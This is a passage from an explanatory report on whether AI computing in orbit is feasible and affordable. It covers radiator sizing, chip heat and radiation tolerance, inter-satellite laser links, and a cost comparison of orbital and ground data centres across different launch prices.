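where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, would be 1 for a perfect radiator and is about 0.9 for a good coating.

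AI1's average computing load is 120 kilowatts, and practically all of that electricity turns into heat. A flat panel at 300 K (27 °C) that radiates from both faces would need

120,000 ÷ (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴) ≈ 145 square metres.

At 350 K (77 °C) it would need only 78 square metres, because the output rises with the fourth power of the temperature.

The panel also absorbs heat from outside. Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square metre, and at an altitude of 600 kilometres a face pointing at Earth would absorb about 180. Direct sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, so a white surface that absorbed 20% of it would absorb another 272.

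| Panel temperature | No outside heat | One face towards Earth | Full sunlight on the other face too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 145 m² | 186 m² | 321 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 78 m² | 89 m² | 111 m² |

AI1 should be able to avoid the conditions in the last column. In an orbit along the line between day and night, the Sun stays to one side, so a radiator can stay edge-on to the Sun. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of spacecraft limits and costs, treats this as essential for megawatt-sized satellites, whose radiators would have to be kept almost entirely out of direct sunlight.

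Radiators could also go on the shaded backs of the solar panels, as *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests. This removes the need for a separate structure, but only one face can then radiate, so the required radiator area doubles.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) goes further and proposes spreading the chips themselves over the solar panels. By a rough calculation, a panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight and radiates from both faces would settle at about 331 K (58 °C), which is cool enough for computing, even if some of the energy passes through a chip first. The drawback is that the chips sit half a metre apart, and the 800-gigabit-per-second copper links between them are far slower than those in a modern rack.

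### Why Musk wants a hotter chip

Musk wants chips for space to run hotter than chips on the ground, which would allow a smaller and lighter radiator. If a radiator weighs 3 kilograms per square metre, running it at 350 K instead of 300 K would save about 200 kilograms, a tenth of AI1's implied weight.

Everything between the chip and the radiator has to get hotter too. Kyber Galaxy, a computer with 72 Rubin processors that Nvidia and SpaceX announced on December 1, uses the usual arrangement. A liquid loop carries heat from the processors to fold-out radiators, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips will always be hotter than the radiators, probably by tens of degrees.

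Running a chip hotter steeply increases leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. If leakage made up 10% of a chip's power and then doubled, the chip would use 10% more electricity. The radiator at 350 K would grow from 78 to 86 square metres, still far less than 145, but the solar panels would also have to grow by a tenth.

Heat also wears chips out faster. Engineers often estimate this with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with temperature. By this estimate, with a commonly used activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 90 °C ages about 3.7 times as fast as one at 70 °C. That may be acceptable in a satellite meant to last about five years, if the chip would last much longer than that at 70 °C.

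Temperature changes would also strain the solder joints. Even an orbit along the day-night line passes through Earth's shadow for part of the year, for up to about 20 minutes on each lap. During that period, the chips would cool down and warm up about 15 times a day unless batteries kept them running.

HBM will probably set D3's temperature limit. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that drains faster when hot, so above about 85 °C it has to refresh more often, which takes power and time. Makers typically want it below roughly 95 °C. If D3's HBM runs 35 degrees hotter than the radiator, the radiator can't go above about 60 °C and needs an area of around 95 square metres. Tesla can design its own circuits to tolerate more heat, but for HBM it would have to persuade a memory maker to do the same or cool the memory with a separate loop.

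Nvidia hasn't shown how well its own satellite design handles heat. It projects up to 3.6 exaFLOPS per satellite (an exaFLOPS is a million trillion operations a second). That is exactly 72 times Rubin's 50-petaFLOPS headline rating, so the projection allows for no slowdown from heat. GeekRadar points out that Nvidia has published no figure for sustained computing speed, and that even with plenty of electricity, a satellite's chips may have to slow down if it can't get rid of the heat.

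### What radiation does to a chip

Most of the particles that matter in AI1's orbit are cosmic rays from outside the solar system and protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field. The two kinds affect chips differently.

Total ionising dose is the damage that builds up over years. Passing particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which changes how its transistors switch. Engineers measure the dose in rads, a unit of absorbed energy.

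A single particle can also flip a bit in memory or disturb a calculation. This doesn't damage the hardware, and rewriting the bit or repeating the calculation fixes the error if the system detects it. If the particle hits a control circuit, the whole chip may hang until it restarts.

Latch-up is rarer and more dangerous. Most chips contain unintended paths between the power supply and ground, and a particle can switch one on. A large current then flows until something cuts the power, and it can burn out the chip.

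Radiation leaves less trapped charge in the thin insulating layers of smaller transistors, but these transistors also hold each bit with less charge, so a particle can flip it more easily. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a design for a satellite AI chip, notes that one particle is also more likely to flip several neighbouring bits in newer processes. D3 will presumably use an advanced process, so older satellite chips are a poor guide to how it would behave.

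### Google's proton-beam test

The most useful public test of a large AI chip comes from Project Suncatcher, Google's research programme on data centres in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a Trillium TPU, one of Google's data-centre chips, in a 67-megaelectronvolt proton beam. The beam was 8 centimetres wide, enough to cover both the processor and its HBM. During the test the chip ran memory checks, heavy arithmetic and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

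The team used standard modelling tools to calculate that a satellite in an orbit similar to AI1's, with shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 in five years. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) wrongly describes the yearly dose as observed by Google. The last column of the table shows the test results divided by the yearly dose.

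| What happened in the beam | Dose | Equivalent in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without any warning | One per 14.4 to 20 rads | 8 to 10 a year per chip |
| HBM error too large to correct | One per 44 rads | 3 to 4 a year per chip |
| Crash caused by the host computer's memory | One per 400 rads | One every 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host computer's processor | One per 450 rads | One every 3 years |
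| Crash of the TPU | One per 5,000 rads | One every 33 years |
| First signs of lasting damage in HBM | 2,000 rads | After 13 years |
| Lasting failure elsewhere in the TPU | None up to 15,000 rads | None in 100 years |

Surviving the radiation looks like the smaller problem. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the part most sensitive to total radiation dose, but it withstood more than two and a half times the dose expected over five years. The processor tolerated at least 20 times the five-year dose.

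Errors will be common on a satellite with many chips. If AI1 carried 62 processors that behaved like this TPU, it would produce a silent wrong result about every 16 hours and an uncorrectable HBM error about every 42 hours. Google's team thought the silent errors were probably acceptable for inference, where a chip that gives one answer a second would get roughly one in 3 million wrong.

The test is weaker evidence about latch-up, because it used protons, which are light and usually deposit little charge where they pass. Cosmic rays include much heavier nuclei, such as iron, which are rarer but far more likely to cause latch-up, so space agencies normally test for it with beams of heavy ions. The team reported no heavy-ion test. It also exposed only one chip to 15,000 rads, and the beam delivered years of radiation in hours or less, without the years of heat and ageing that a chip in orbit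 would also undergo.

D3 could withstand radiation better or worse than the TPU. A larger chip is hit by more radiation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the long trend towards chips less sensitive to radiation ended at about the 5-nanometre process.

### Other tests, and the first chips in orbit

A smaller experiment shows how an AI chip can keep running while giving wrong answers. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, tested an unprotected accelerator that sorted ten images into categories. After one disturbance, it ran at normal speed but misclassified 39 images in a row, naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. Something in its memory had presumably stayed corrupted. Repeating each calculation on the same chip would not have exposed the mistake.

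All nine faults in that experiment occurred when the team used a wide beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the board, and none occurred when they aimed a narrower beam at the processor. Nine faults are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that toughening only D3 would not be enough.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) cites previous work that found two earlier AI chips, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU, suitable only for short missions in low orbit. Both are small, low-power chips for cameras and other devices, so the Trillium result is more relevant to D3.

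There is still little evidence of how AI chips hold up in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025. *Space-CIM* (2026) describes this as the first use of an H100 in space and reports that the chip trained nanoGPT, a small language model. This shows that the chip survived launch and could do useful work, but Starcloud doesn't seem to have published how often radiation caused errors.

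Google began its own test on October 1, 2026, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched a prototype satellite carrying four TPUs (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The satellite had returned its first AI response by the end of the month (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). If the beam results are right and the chips run around the clock, the four TPUs should produce about 35 silent errors in a year, enough for a rough check of the prediction.

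### What protection costs

Shielding is simple but heavy. Ten millimetres of aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so a computer with 4 square metres of outer surface would need 108 kilograms, about 5% of AI1's weight. Shielding mainly reduces the total dose by stopping slower particles. The protons in Google's beam can cross about 18 millimetres of aluminium, so similar protons in orbit would pass through a 10-millimetre shield.

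Error-correcting memory stores extra bits used to detect and correct errors. A common version adds eight bits to every group of 64, taking 12.5% more memory, and can correct one flipped bit or detect two. Satellites also "scrub" their memory, regularly reading it and rewriting any damaged bits before a second error occurs in the same group.

SRAM needs this as much as HBM does. *Safe-NEureka* gives a rate of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day for one commercial SRAM in a much higher orbit, 36,000 kilometres up. At that rate, the 440 MB of SRAM on Tesla's old D1 chip would have about 16 flips a day. The rate would differ in AI1's orbit and on a newer process, but a chip with that much unprotected SRAM would be a bad choice for space.

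Error correction in memory does not protect against arithmetic errors. The safest remedy is to do every calculation on three circuits and take the majority answer, but this needs about three times the area and power. On AI1, that would leave only 40 of the 120 kilowatts for useful work. For matrix multiplication, a method with less overhead is to add a row of column totals and check that they still match the columns afterwards. This adds less than 1% to the work for a matrix with 128 rows, but it only covers the multiplications.

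Engineers can also harden the circuits themselves. One memory cell uses 12 transistors instead of six, so that a particle has to disturb two places at once to flip the bit. Another approach puts an insulating layer under the transistors, which blocks the path that causes latch-up. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* reports that Starlink satellites use some radiation-hardened chips, but rules them out for affordable AI computing because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind.

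That objection applies to hardening a whole chip. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends hardening only the functions that most need it and using ordinary commercial hardware for the rest, with checks on its results. Designing its own chip could help Tesla most here, because an operator that buys finished chips can't choose which parts to harden. In a parallel processor, a fault in the scheduler, which hands out work, can spoil the results of many arithmetic units, while a fault in one multiplier spoils much less. Tesla could build in three copies of the scheduler without duplicating the multipliers, which would add little area and barely slow the chip.

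Nvidia is doing some of this for its customers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX* lists radiation tolerance and recovery from bit flips among Kyber Galaxy's features. Nvidia hasn't published how much work this recovery interrupts, which will matter more than whether the computer recovers.

### Laser links between satellites

Several AI1s training one model together would depend on the laser links between them. The commercial laser links that Google's team surveyed carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second for an entire satellite. In Google's data centres, each TPU has its own links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

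The team wants about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) a second between satellites. It would use the same kind of equipment as a data centre, sending 24 colours of infrared light through one telescope:

24 × 400 gigabits ≈ 9,600 gigabits a second.

This equipment needs much more light than ordinary satellite links, about 0.24 milliwatts at the receiver. After 5,000 kilometres, the beam has spread so widely that at most 0.0016 milliwatts arrives, 150 times too little. Halving the distance quadruples the light, so the satellites have to be about 12 times closer. The team puts the practical limit for 24 colours at about 300 kilometres. At around a kilometre, four smaller telescopes with separate beams could fit in the area of one, which would quadruple the capacity.

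In the laboratory, the team has reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction, about a twelfth of the full design.

Even the full link would be slow compared with the links inside a rack. It carries 1,200 GB a second, or about 19 GB a second for each of 62 processors. Nvidia's links carry 3,600 GB a second for each Rubin in a rack.

Suppose, for example, that eight AI1s train a 70-billion-parameter model, each satellite holds a full copy, and each step covers 4 million tokens. With the processors and efficiency assumed earlier for AI1, the arithmetic takes about 1.7 seconds a step. The corrections come to 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the usual method of combining them has each satellite send about 245 GB. That takes 10 seconds over a Starlink laser at 25 GB a second, so the processors would be idle about 85% of the time. Google's proposed link would cut the exchange to 0.2 seconds.

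The satellites could also do 100 training steps between exchanges. Exchanges over the Starlink laser would then take only about 5% of the time, even without a close formation. But the copies of the model would diverge in the meantime, so they may learn less from each step. How much D3 needs nearby satellites will depend on how well this works for the largest models.

### Flying in close formation

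Google's team simulated 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows its own slightly different orbit, and the group stretches and contracts twice on every lap. Earth's gravity produces most of this motion, so the satellites need very little thrust to stay in formation. In the simulation, correcting for Earth's uneven shape took less than 3 metres a second of extra speed a year for a satellite a kilometre from the centre.

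AI1 would be an awkward fit because it is 70 metres across. Two of them with their centres 100 metres apart could have only 30 metres between their tips. They might also shade each other's solar panels or block each other's radiators. A wider formation would be safer but would allow fewer parallel beams.

Errors also add up across a formation. If each of the 81 satellites had 62 processors with the TPU's error rates, the group would have a silent error about every 12 minutes and an uncorrectable HBM error about every half hour. An HBM error stops the job, which can restart from a saved copy. A silent error may be worse, because the satellites share their corrections to the model, and a bad one can spread to every copy. Many small errors would probably do no lasting harm, since training is already noisy, but *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* leaves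 their effect on training for further study.

### Why inference is easier

A whole model for inference fits on one satellite. Kyber Galaxy's 72 Rubins have about 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for 41 copies of a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each. The satellites don't have to exchange data while they work, so they can fly hundreds of kilometres apart.

Inference also needs little communication with the ground. A token of text takes about 4 bytes, so a satellite producing a million tokens a second would send only 4 megabytes a second. Images and video need far more. Uploading a new 500 GB model at 25 GB a second would take 20 seconds.

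An error in inference usually spoils one answer, and the user can ask again. Corrupted weights are more serious because they can spoil every later answer, as in the experiment with the 39 images. A satellite can guard against this by regularly checking its weights against a stored checksum and running test questions with known answers through the model.

Companies' plans reflect these differences. Nvidia and SpaceX intend Kyber Galaxy for inference and for analysing satellite images. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that Starcloud will also use its new money for inference.

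### When something breaks

In Google's data centres, technicians replace failed TPUs by hand, which is fairly cheap. Nobody can do that on thousands of satellites, so the simplest solution is to launch spares. If 5% of a satellite's processors failed each year, about 56 of 72 would still work after five years. AI1's average power can run only about 62 GB300s, so a full rack of 72 would include about ten spares from the start.

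Spare processors don't help if a shared part fails. A broken pump, for example, could stop the cooling for the whole rack. Google's team therefore prefers systems without moving parts, such as heat pipes, where possible. SpaceX could instead fit a second pump. A radiator of about 100 square metres is also a large target for small pieces of debris, so SpaceX could divide the liquid loop to prevent one puncture from draining all of it.

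Once too much of a satellite has failed, SpaceX would have to replace all of it, including solar panels and radiators that might still work. The need for replacements also limits the constellation's size. If satellites last five years and Gigasat builds 8,300 a year, the number in orbit would level off at about 42,000, because every new satellite would then replace an old one.

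## Could computing in orbit be cheaper than on the ground?

At the launch prices of late 2026, computing in orbit costs more than on the ground. Launching one kilowatt's worth of satellite costs more than five years of power, cooling and buildings for the same chips on the ground. Orbit could become roughly 10% cheaper if the launch price fell from about $1,500 to $200 a kilogram and the satellites were as light as SpaceX promises and as cheap as its competitor Starcloud hopes. The saving would be small because chips make up most of the cost in both places.

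### Sunlight, permits and cheaper rockets

Supporters of orbital data centres first point out that solar panels receive more sunlight in space. In the right orbit, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts almost all the time, or 32.7 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with six or seven at a good desert site. This is how SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) arrives at its figure of more than five times as much solar energy per unit area as on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an independent study, puts the gain at three to five times. The panels also need no weatherproofing, and the satellite doesn't need a large battery to get through the night.

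Supporters also expect orbital data centres to be faster to build. US electricity generation grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, and connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years. A satellite needs a licence and a rocket, but no land, building permit or power line. In its application to the FCC, SpaceX said "near-constant" solar power would cut operating costs and environmental harm, according to Gizmodo.

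Forethought puts AI hardware at $25,600 per kilowatt, so each year it sits idle waiting for power wastes about $5,100 per kilowatt if it lasts five years. But companies can also avoid that wait on Earth by generating their own power. In Forethought's model, a site with its own solar panels and gas turbines can cost slightly less than one on the grid, although buyers face long waits for turbines too. R&D World reports that Musk's xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 processors, in 122 days.

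The last part of the case is that launch prices are falling. SpaceX cites NASA figures of $18,500 a kilogram for the historical average and $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 in 2010. Its Falcon Heavy lowered that to about $1,400, according to Contrary Research. SpaceX aims for Starship launches to cost at least 99% less than the historical average, or no more than $185 a kilogram.

### Musk's forecast and SpaceX's warning

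At Davos in January 2026, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Forethought quotes him, probably from the same occasion, as predicting that space would be "the lowest-cost place to put AI" in "two years, maybe three", which would mean between January 2028 and January 2029. Forethought also attributes to him a forecast of two and a half to three years but doesn't date it.

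SpaceX was more careful with investors. It warned in its registration statement that its plans for orbital computing "involve significant technical complexity and unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability", according to an excerpt in The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects to fail.

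SpaceX said in its June filing that it expected to deploy its first AI satellites "as early as 2028". For Musk's forecast to come true, orbit would have to become the cheapest option within about a year of the first launch.

### The cost of one kilowatt

The yearly cost of a kilowatt of computing in orbit is

(launch price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt + satellite + chips) ÷ years of service.

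SpaceX's figure for AI1, 70 kilowatts per ton, means 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought puts the current launch price at about $1,500 a kilogram:

$1,500 × 14.3 ≈ $21,400 per kilowatt.

At $200 a kilogram, launch would cost about $2,900.

*Crunching the numbers* reports that Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expects the satellite without its processors to cost "less than $5 per watt", or less than $5,000 per kilowatt. Forethought estimates that a grid-connected data centre on the ground costs $37,600 per kilowatt over five years. Excluding the hardware, the cost is $12,000 per kilowatt.

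| Cost per kilowatt over five years | Orbit at $1,500/kg | Orbit at $200/kg | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $21,400 | $2,900 | None |
| Satellite | $5,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Power, cooling, buildings, land, staff and taxes | None | None | $12,000 |
| Chips and other computing hardware | $25,600 | $25,600 | $25,600 |
| Total | $52,000 | $33,500 | $37,600 |

Orbit costs 38% more than the ground at today's launch price and 11% less at $200 a kilogram. The two are equal at about $490:

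($12,000 − $5,000) ÷ 14.3 ≈ $490 per kilogram.

These figures favor orbit because the satellite's weight and price are both targets. *Crunching the numbers* estimates that today's Starlink satellites cost $22 per watt, though AI satellites should be cheaper because they need less communications equipment. At $22 per watt, the satellite alone would cost more than the $12,000 for computing on the ground, so orbit would be more expensive even if launches were free.

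The satellites' weight is also uncertain. If SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton refers to AI1's peak load, the satellite weighs about 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average load. Forethought seems to assume much heavier satellites. One of its scenarios uses 1,095 Starship launches to put up about 4 gigawatts, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt if each rocket carries 150 tons. At that weight, computing in orbit would cost 3% more than on the ground even if launch cost only $200 a kilogram.

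Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9% of its computing power a year to failures and needs about 40% more launches and satellite hardware to make up for it. In the example, the extra launches and hardware would reduce the saving at $200 a kilogram from 11% to 3% and lower the break-even price from $490 to about $250.

### How long the satellite has to last

A satellite operator pays for almost everything before the satellite starts working, so each extra year of service lowers the yearly cost considerably. On the ground, a building can outlast several generations of chips, and the operator pays for electricity over time. The next table uses the same costs, assumes chips last equally long in orbit and on the ground, and ignores failures and interest.

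| Working life | Orbit at $1,500/kg, per year | Orbit at $200/kg, per year | Ground, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $17,300 | $11,200 | $10,900 |
| 5 years | $10,400 | $6,700 | $7,500 |
| 8 years | $6,500 | $4,200 | $5,600 |

Everything except the chips costs about $2,400 a year on the ground. At a launch price of $200 a kilogram, the launch and satellite together cost $7,900, so they pay for themselves after 3.3 years. At $1,500 a kilogram, that takes 11 years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date.

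An early failure would be much worse for the satellite's owner. If a satellite launched at $200 a kilogram failed after three years while the same chips on the ground lasted five, computing in orbit would cost 48% more per year of service than on the ground.

### Why free electricity saves so little

A kilowatt of chips running continuously for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large industrial customers pay in the United States, that costs about $3,500, or 9% of the ground total. Cooling adds a little more. Computing in orbit also avoids the cost of buildings and staff, but even if the launch and the satellite were free, it could save no more than $12,000, about a third of the ground total.

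That share will shrink if chips get more expensive. Nvidia's guidance for its next large systems points towards $100 per watt, or $100,000 per kilowatt, according to Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*. Electricity would then be about 3% of the total cost. Orbit's advantage at $200 a kilogram would still be about $4,100, but less than 4% of the ground total. Losing an extra 5% of the chips because nobody could repair them would cost $5,000, which would cancel out that advantage.

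Expensive chips also make orbit's disadvantage look smaller. Futurum Group puts the cost before computing hardware at about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, which makes orbit about 4.4 times as expensive. If both also need $100 worth of chips per watt, orbit is only about 1.5 times as expensive. A headline that orbit costs several times as much therefore means little unless it is clear whether chips are included.

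Orbit would also struggle to beat SpaceX's own data centres on cost. A draft of the company's registration statement put the cost of building its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. This must exclude the chips, which cost nearly ten times as much. Even if the buildings lasted only five years, construction and electricity would come to about $6,200 per kilowatt, excluding staff, maintenance and taxes. That is less than the $7,900 for a satellite and its launch at $200 a kilogram. SpaceX removed the $2.7 million figure from the later version of the statement, so it may not be the full cost.

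### Starship's record and price

Starship had flown 15 times by early December 2026, with ten successes and five failures. Most of these were test flights not meant to reach orbit. It first reached orbit on September 28 and did so again on November 13, releasing 26 Starlink satellites each time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

To make launches cheap, SpaceX has to recover and reuse both stages. On the November flight, the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the launch tower. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the next day the tower caught the upper stage, known as the ship, for the first time, after a 22.5-hour flight. Smith's *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX had caught boosters on flights 5, 7 and 8 but has not yet caught one of the current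 version. SpaceX has reflown two boosters, but no ship. The next flight was due no earlier than December 16.

The best public evidence of Starship's price is a contract to launch Starlab, a space station that Voyager Technologies is developing. Voyager disclosed that it would pay $90 million for one launch, which Basenor's *SpaceX Scores $90M Starship Contract to Launch Starlab Space Station* says will happen no earlier than 2028. Okafor (2026) divides the price by a payload of 150 tons to get $600 a kilogram. But SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 tons, which makes it $900 a kilogram. The two orbital flights each carried about 44 tons, which would make it about $2,000.

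SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost. Forethought assumes that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight to operate. With 100 tons on board, $200 a kilogram allows $20 million per flight:

$90 million ÷ 6 + $5 million = $20 million.

Each booster and ship would therefore have to fly six times on average, or about 24 times if they carried only 44 tons. SpaceX has reflown a Falcon 9 booster 34 times, so six flights looks realistic for Starship's booster. The ship is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit at much higher speed, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". The target is also harder to meet because AI1's orbit passes close to the poles, so the rocket gets almost no help from Earth's rotation and can carry less.

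Outside customers may not get such low prices. Kasaboski (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship*, expects the rocket to affect launch prices less than the satellite industry anticipates. This would hurt Starcloud more than SpaceX. But SpaceX also forgoes revenue when it fills a rocket with its own satellites, if a customer would have paid $90 million for the flight.

### What independent estimates found

Forethought's estimates range from unfavourable to fairly favourable, depending mainly on the launch price. Forethought expects computing in orbit to cost the same as on the ground when launches cost about $100 a kilogram. It thinks Starship could reach that price if each rocket flew about ten times, carrying 150 tons per flight. With 100 tons per flight, the price would be $140 a kilogram.

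The consulting firm BCG is more pessimistic, estimating that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones today and still about 1.5 times as much after a decade of realistic improvement. In the example above, orbit costs only 38% more at today's launch price, so BCG must be assuming heavier or more expensive satellites, or leaving out the chips. BCG still sees a market among customers with special needs, such as processing data that must never cross a national border.

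Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer, published an online calculator that lets users choose the assumptions. *Orbital Compute* describes a version in which a gigawatt in orbit needs $9.0 billion of satellites and $22.2 billion of launches. Its energy cost is $891 per megawatt-hour, compared with $398 on the ground. *Crunching the numbers* put more optimistic figures into the same calculator and found that orbit cost only 5% more than the ground.

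| Estimate | Main assumptions | Cost in orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, conservative | $250/kg, chips included | 28% more |
| Forethought, median | $100/kg, servers 17% lighter, chips included | 7% less |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50/kg, servers 54% lighter, chips included | 19% less |
| *Orbital Compute* | $31.2 billion per gigawatt for satellites and launch, no chips listed | 2.2 times as much |
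| *Crunching the numbers* | $500/kg, 70 watts per kilogram, $5 per watt, chips excluded | 5% more |
| BCG, today | Current costs | 2.5 to 3 times as much |
| BCG, after a decade | Realistic improvements | About 1.5 times as much |

The favourable results all depend on launch prices that nobody offers yet and satellites that nobody has built. *Crunching the numbers* uses the same weight and satellite cost as the example above, so its similar result does little to confirm the example.

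Forethought doesn't expect orbit to provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but thinks it could take much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. The consulting firm Bain & Company also thinks orbital data centres could begin to scale up in the early 2030s. SemiAnalysis argues that orbit makes sense only if demand for AI far exceeds what the ground can supply and if radiators, solar arrays and launches become much cheaper. In that case, orbit would only have to be cheaper than the next data centre a company could get built on the ground, not cheaper than an ordinary one.

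### What a cheaper Tesla chip would change

Tesla hasn't given a price for D3, but it has room to undercut Nvidia, whose gross margin is around 75%. If D3 halved the cost of computing hardware to $12,800 per kilowatt, the ground total would fall to $24,800, and the orbital total to $20,700 at a launch price of $200 a kilogram or $39,200 at today's $1,500. Orbit would then be 17% cheaper than the ground at the low launch price, up from 11%, and 58% more expensive at today's price, up from 38%.

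D3 would lower the cost of AI in orbit, but Tesla could use the same cheap chip on the ground, so the gap in dollars between the two would stay the same.

A cheap chip would also have to be efficient. The cost estimates are per kilowatt, and a chip that does less work per watt needs more power, and therefore more satellites, for the same job. At half Nvidia's hardware cost, D3 would have to do at least 66% as much work per watt as Nvidia's chip to be the better buy on the ground. In orbit, it would need 75% at today's launch price and 62% at $200 a kilogram. Tesla hasn't published D3's efficiency, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would meet these thresholds.

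Features designed for space could favour orbit more directly. The hotter chip that Musk wants might save about 200 kilograms of radiator on an AI1. That saving would be worth $2,500 per kilowatt at today's launch price but only about $330 at $200 a kilogram, so the benefit shrinks as falling launch prices make orbit affordable. Better radiation protection might be worth more, if it let the satellite work for longer or with fewer spare chips.

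Tesla would have to pay for D3's design, but the expense matters less at the scale Musk has in mind. A design cost of $1 billion would add $1,000 per kilowatt if Tesla made one gigawatt of chips, and $100 per kilowatt if it made ten gigawatts.

The savings also depend on who makes the chip. Musk expects Terafab to lower chip costs for space data centres, R&D World reports, but SpaceX warns in its prospectus that the factory "may not be successful". If it failed and chips ran short, each D3 that SpaceX launched would be one fewer for a data centre on the ground, where the chip could start work sooner and technicians could repair the machines around it.
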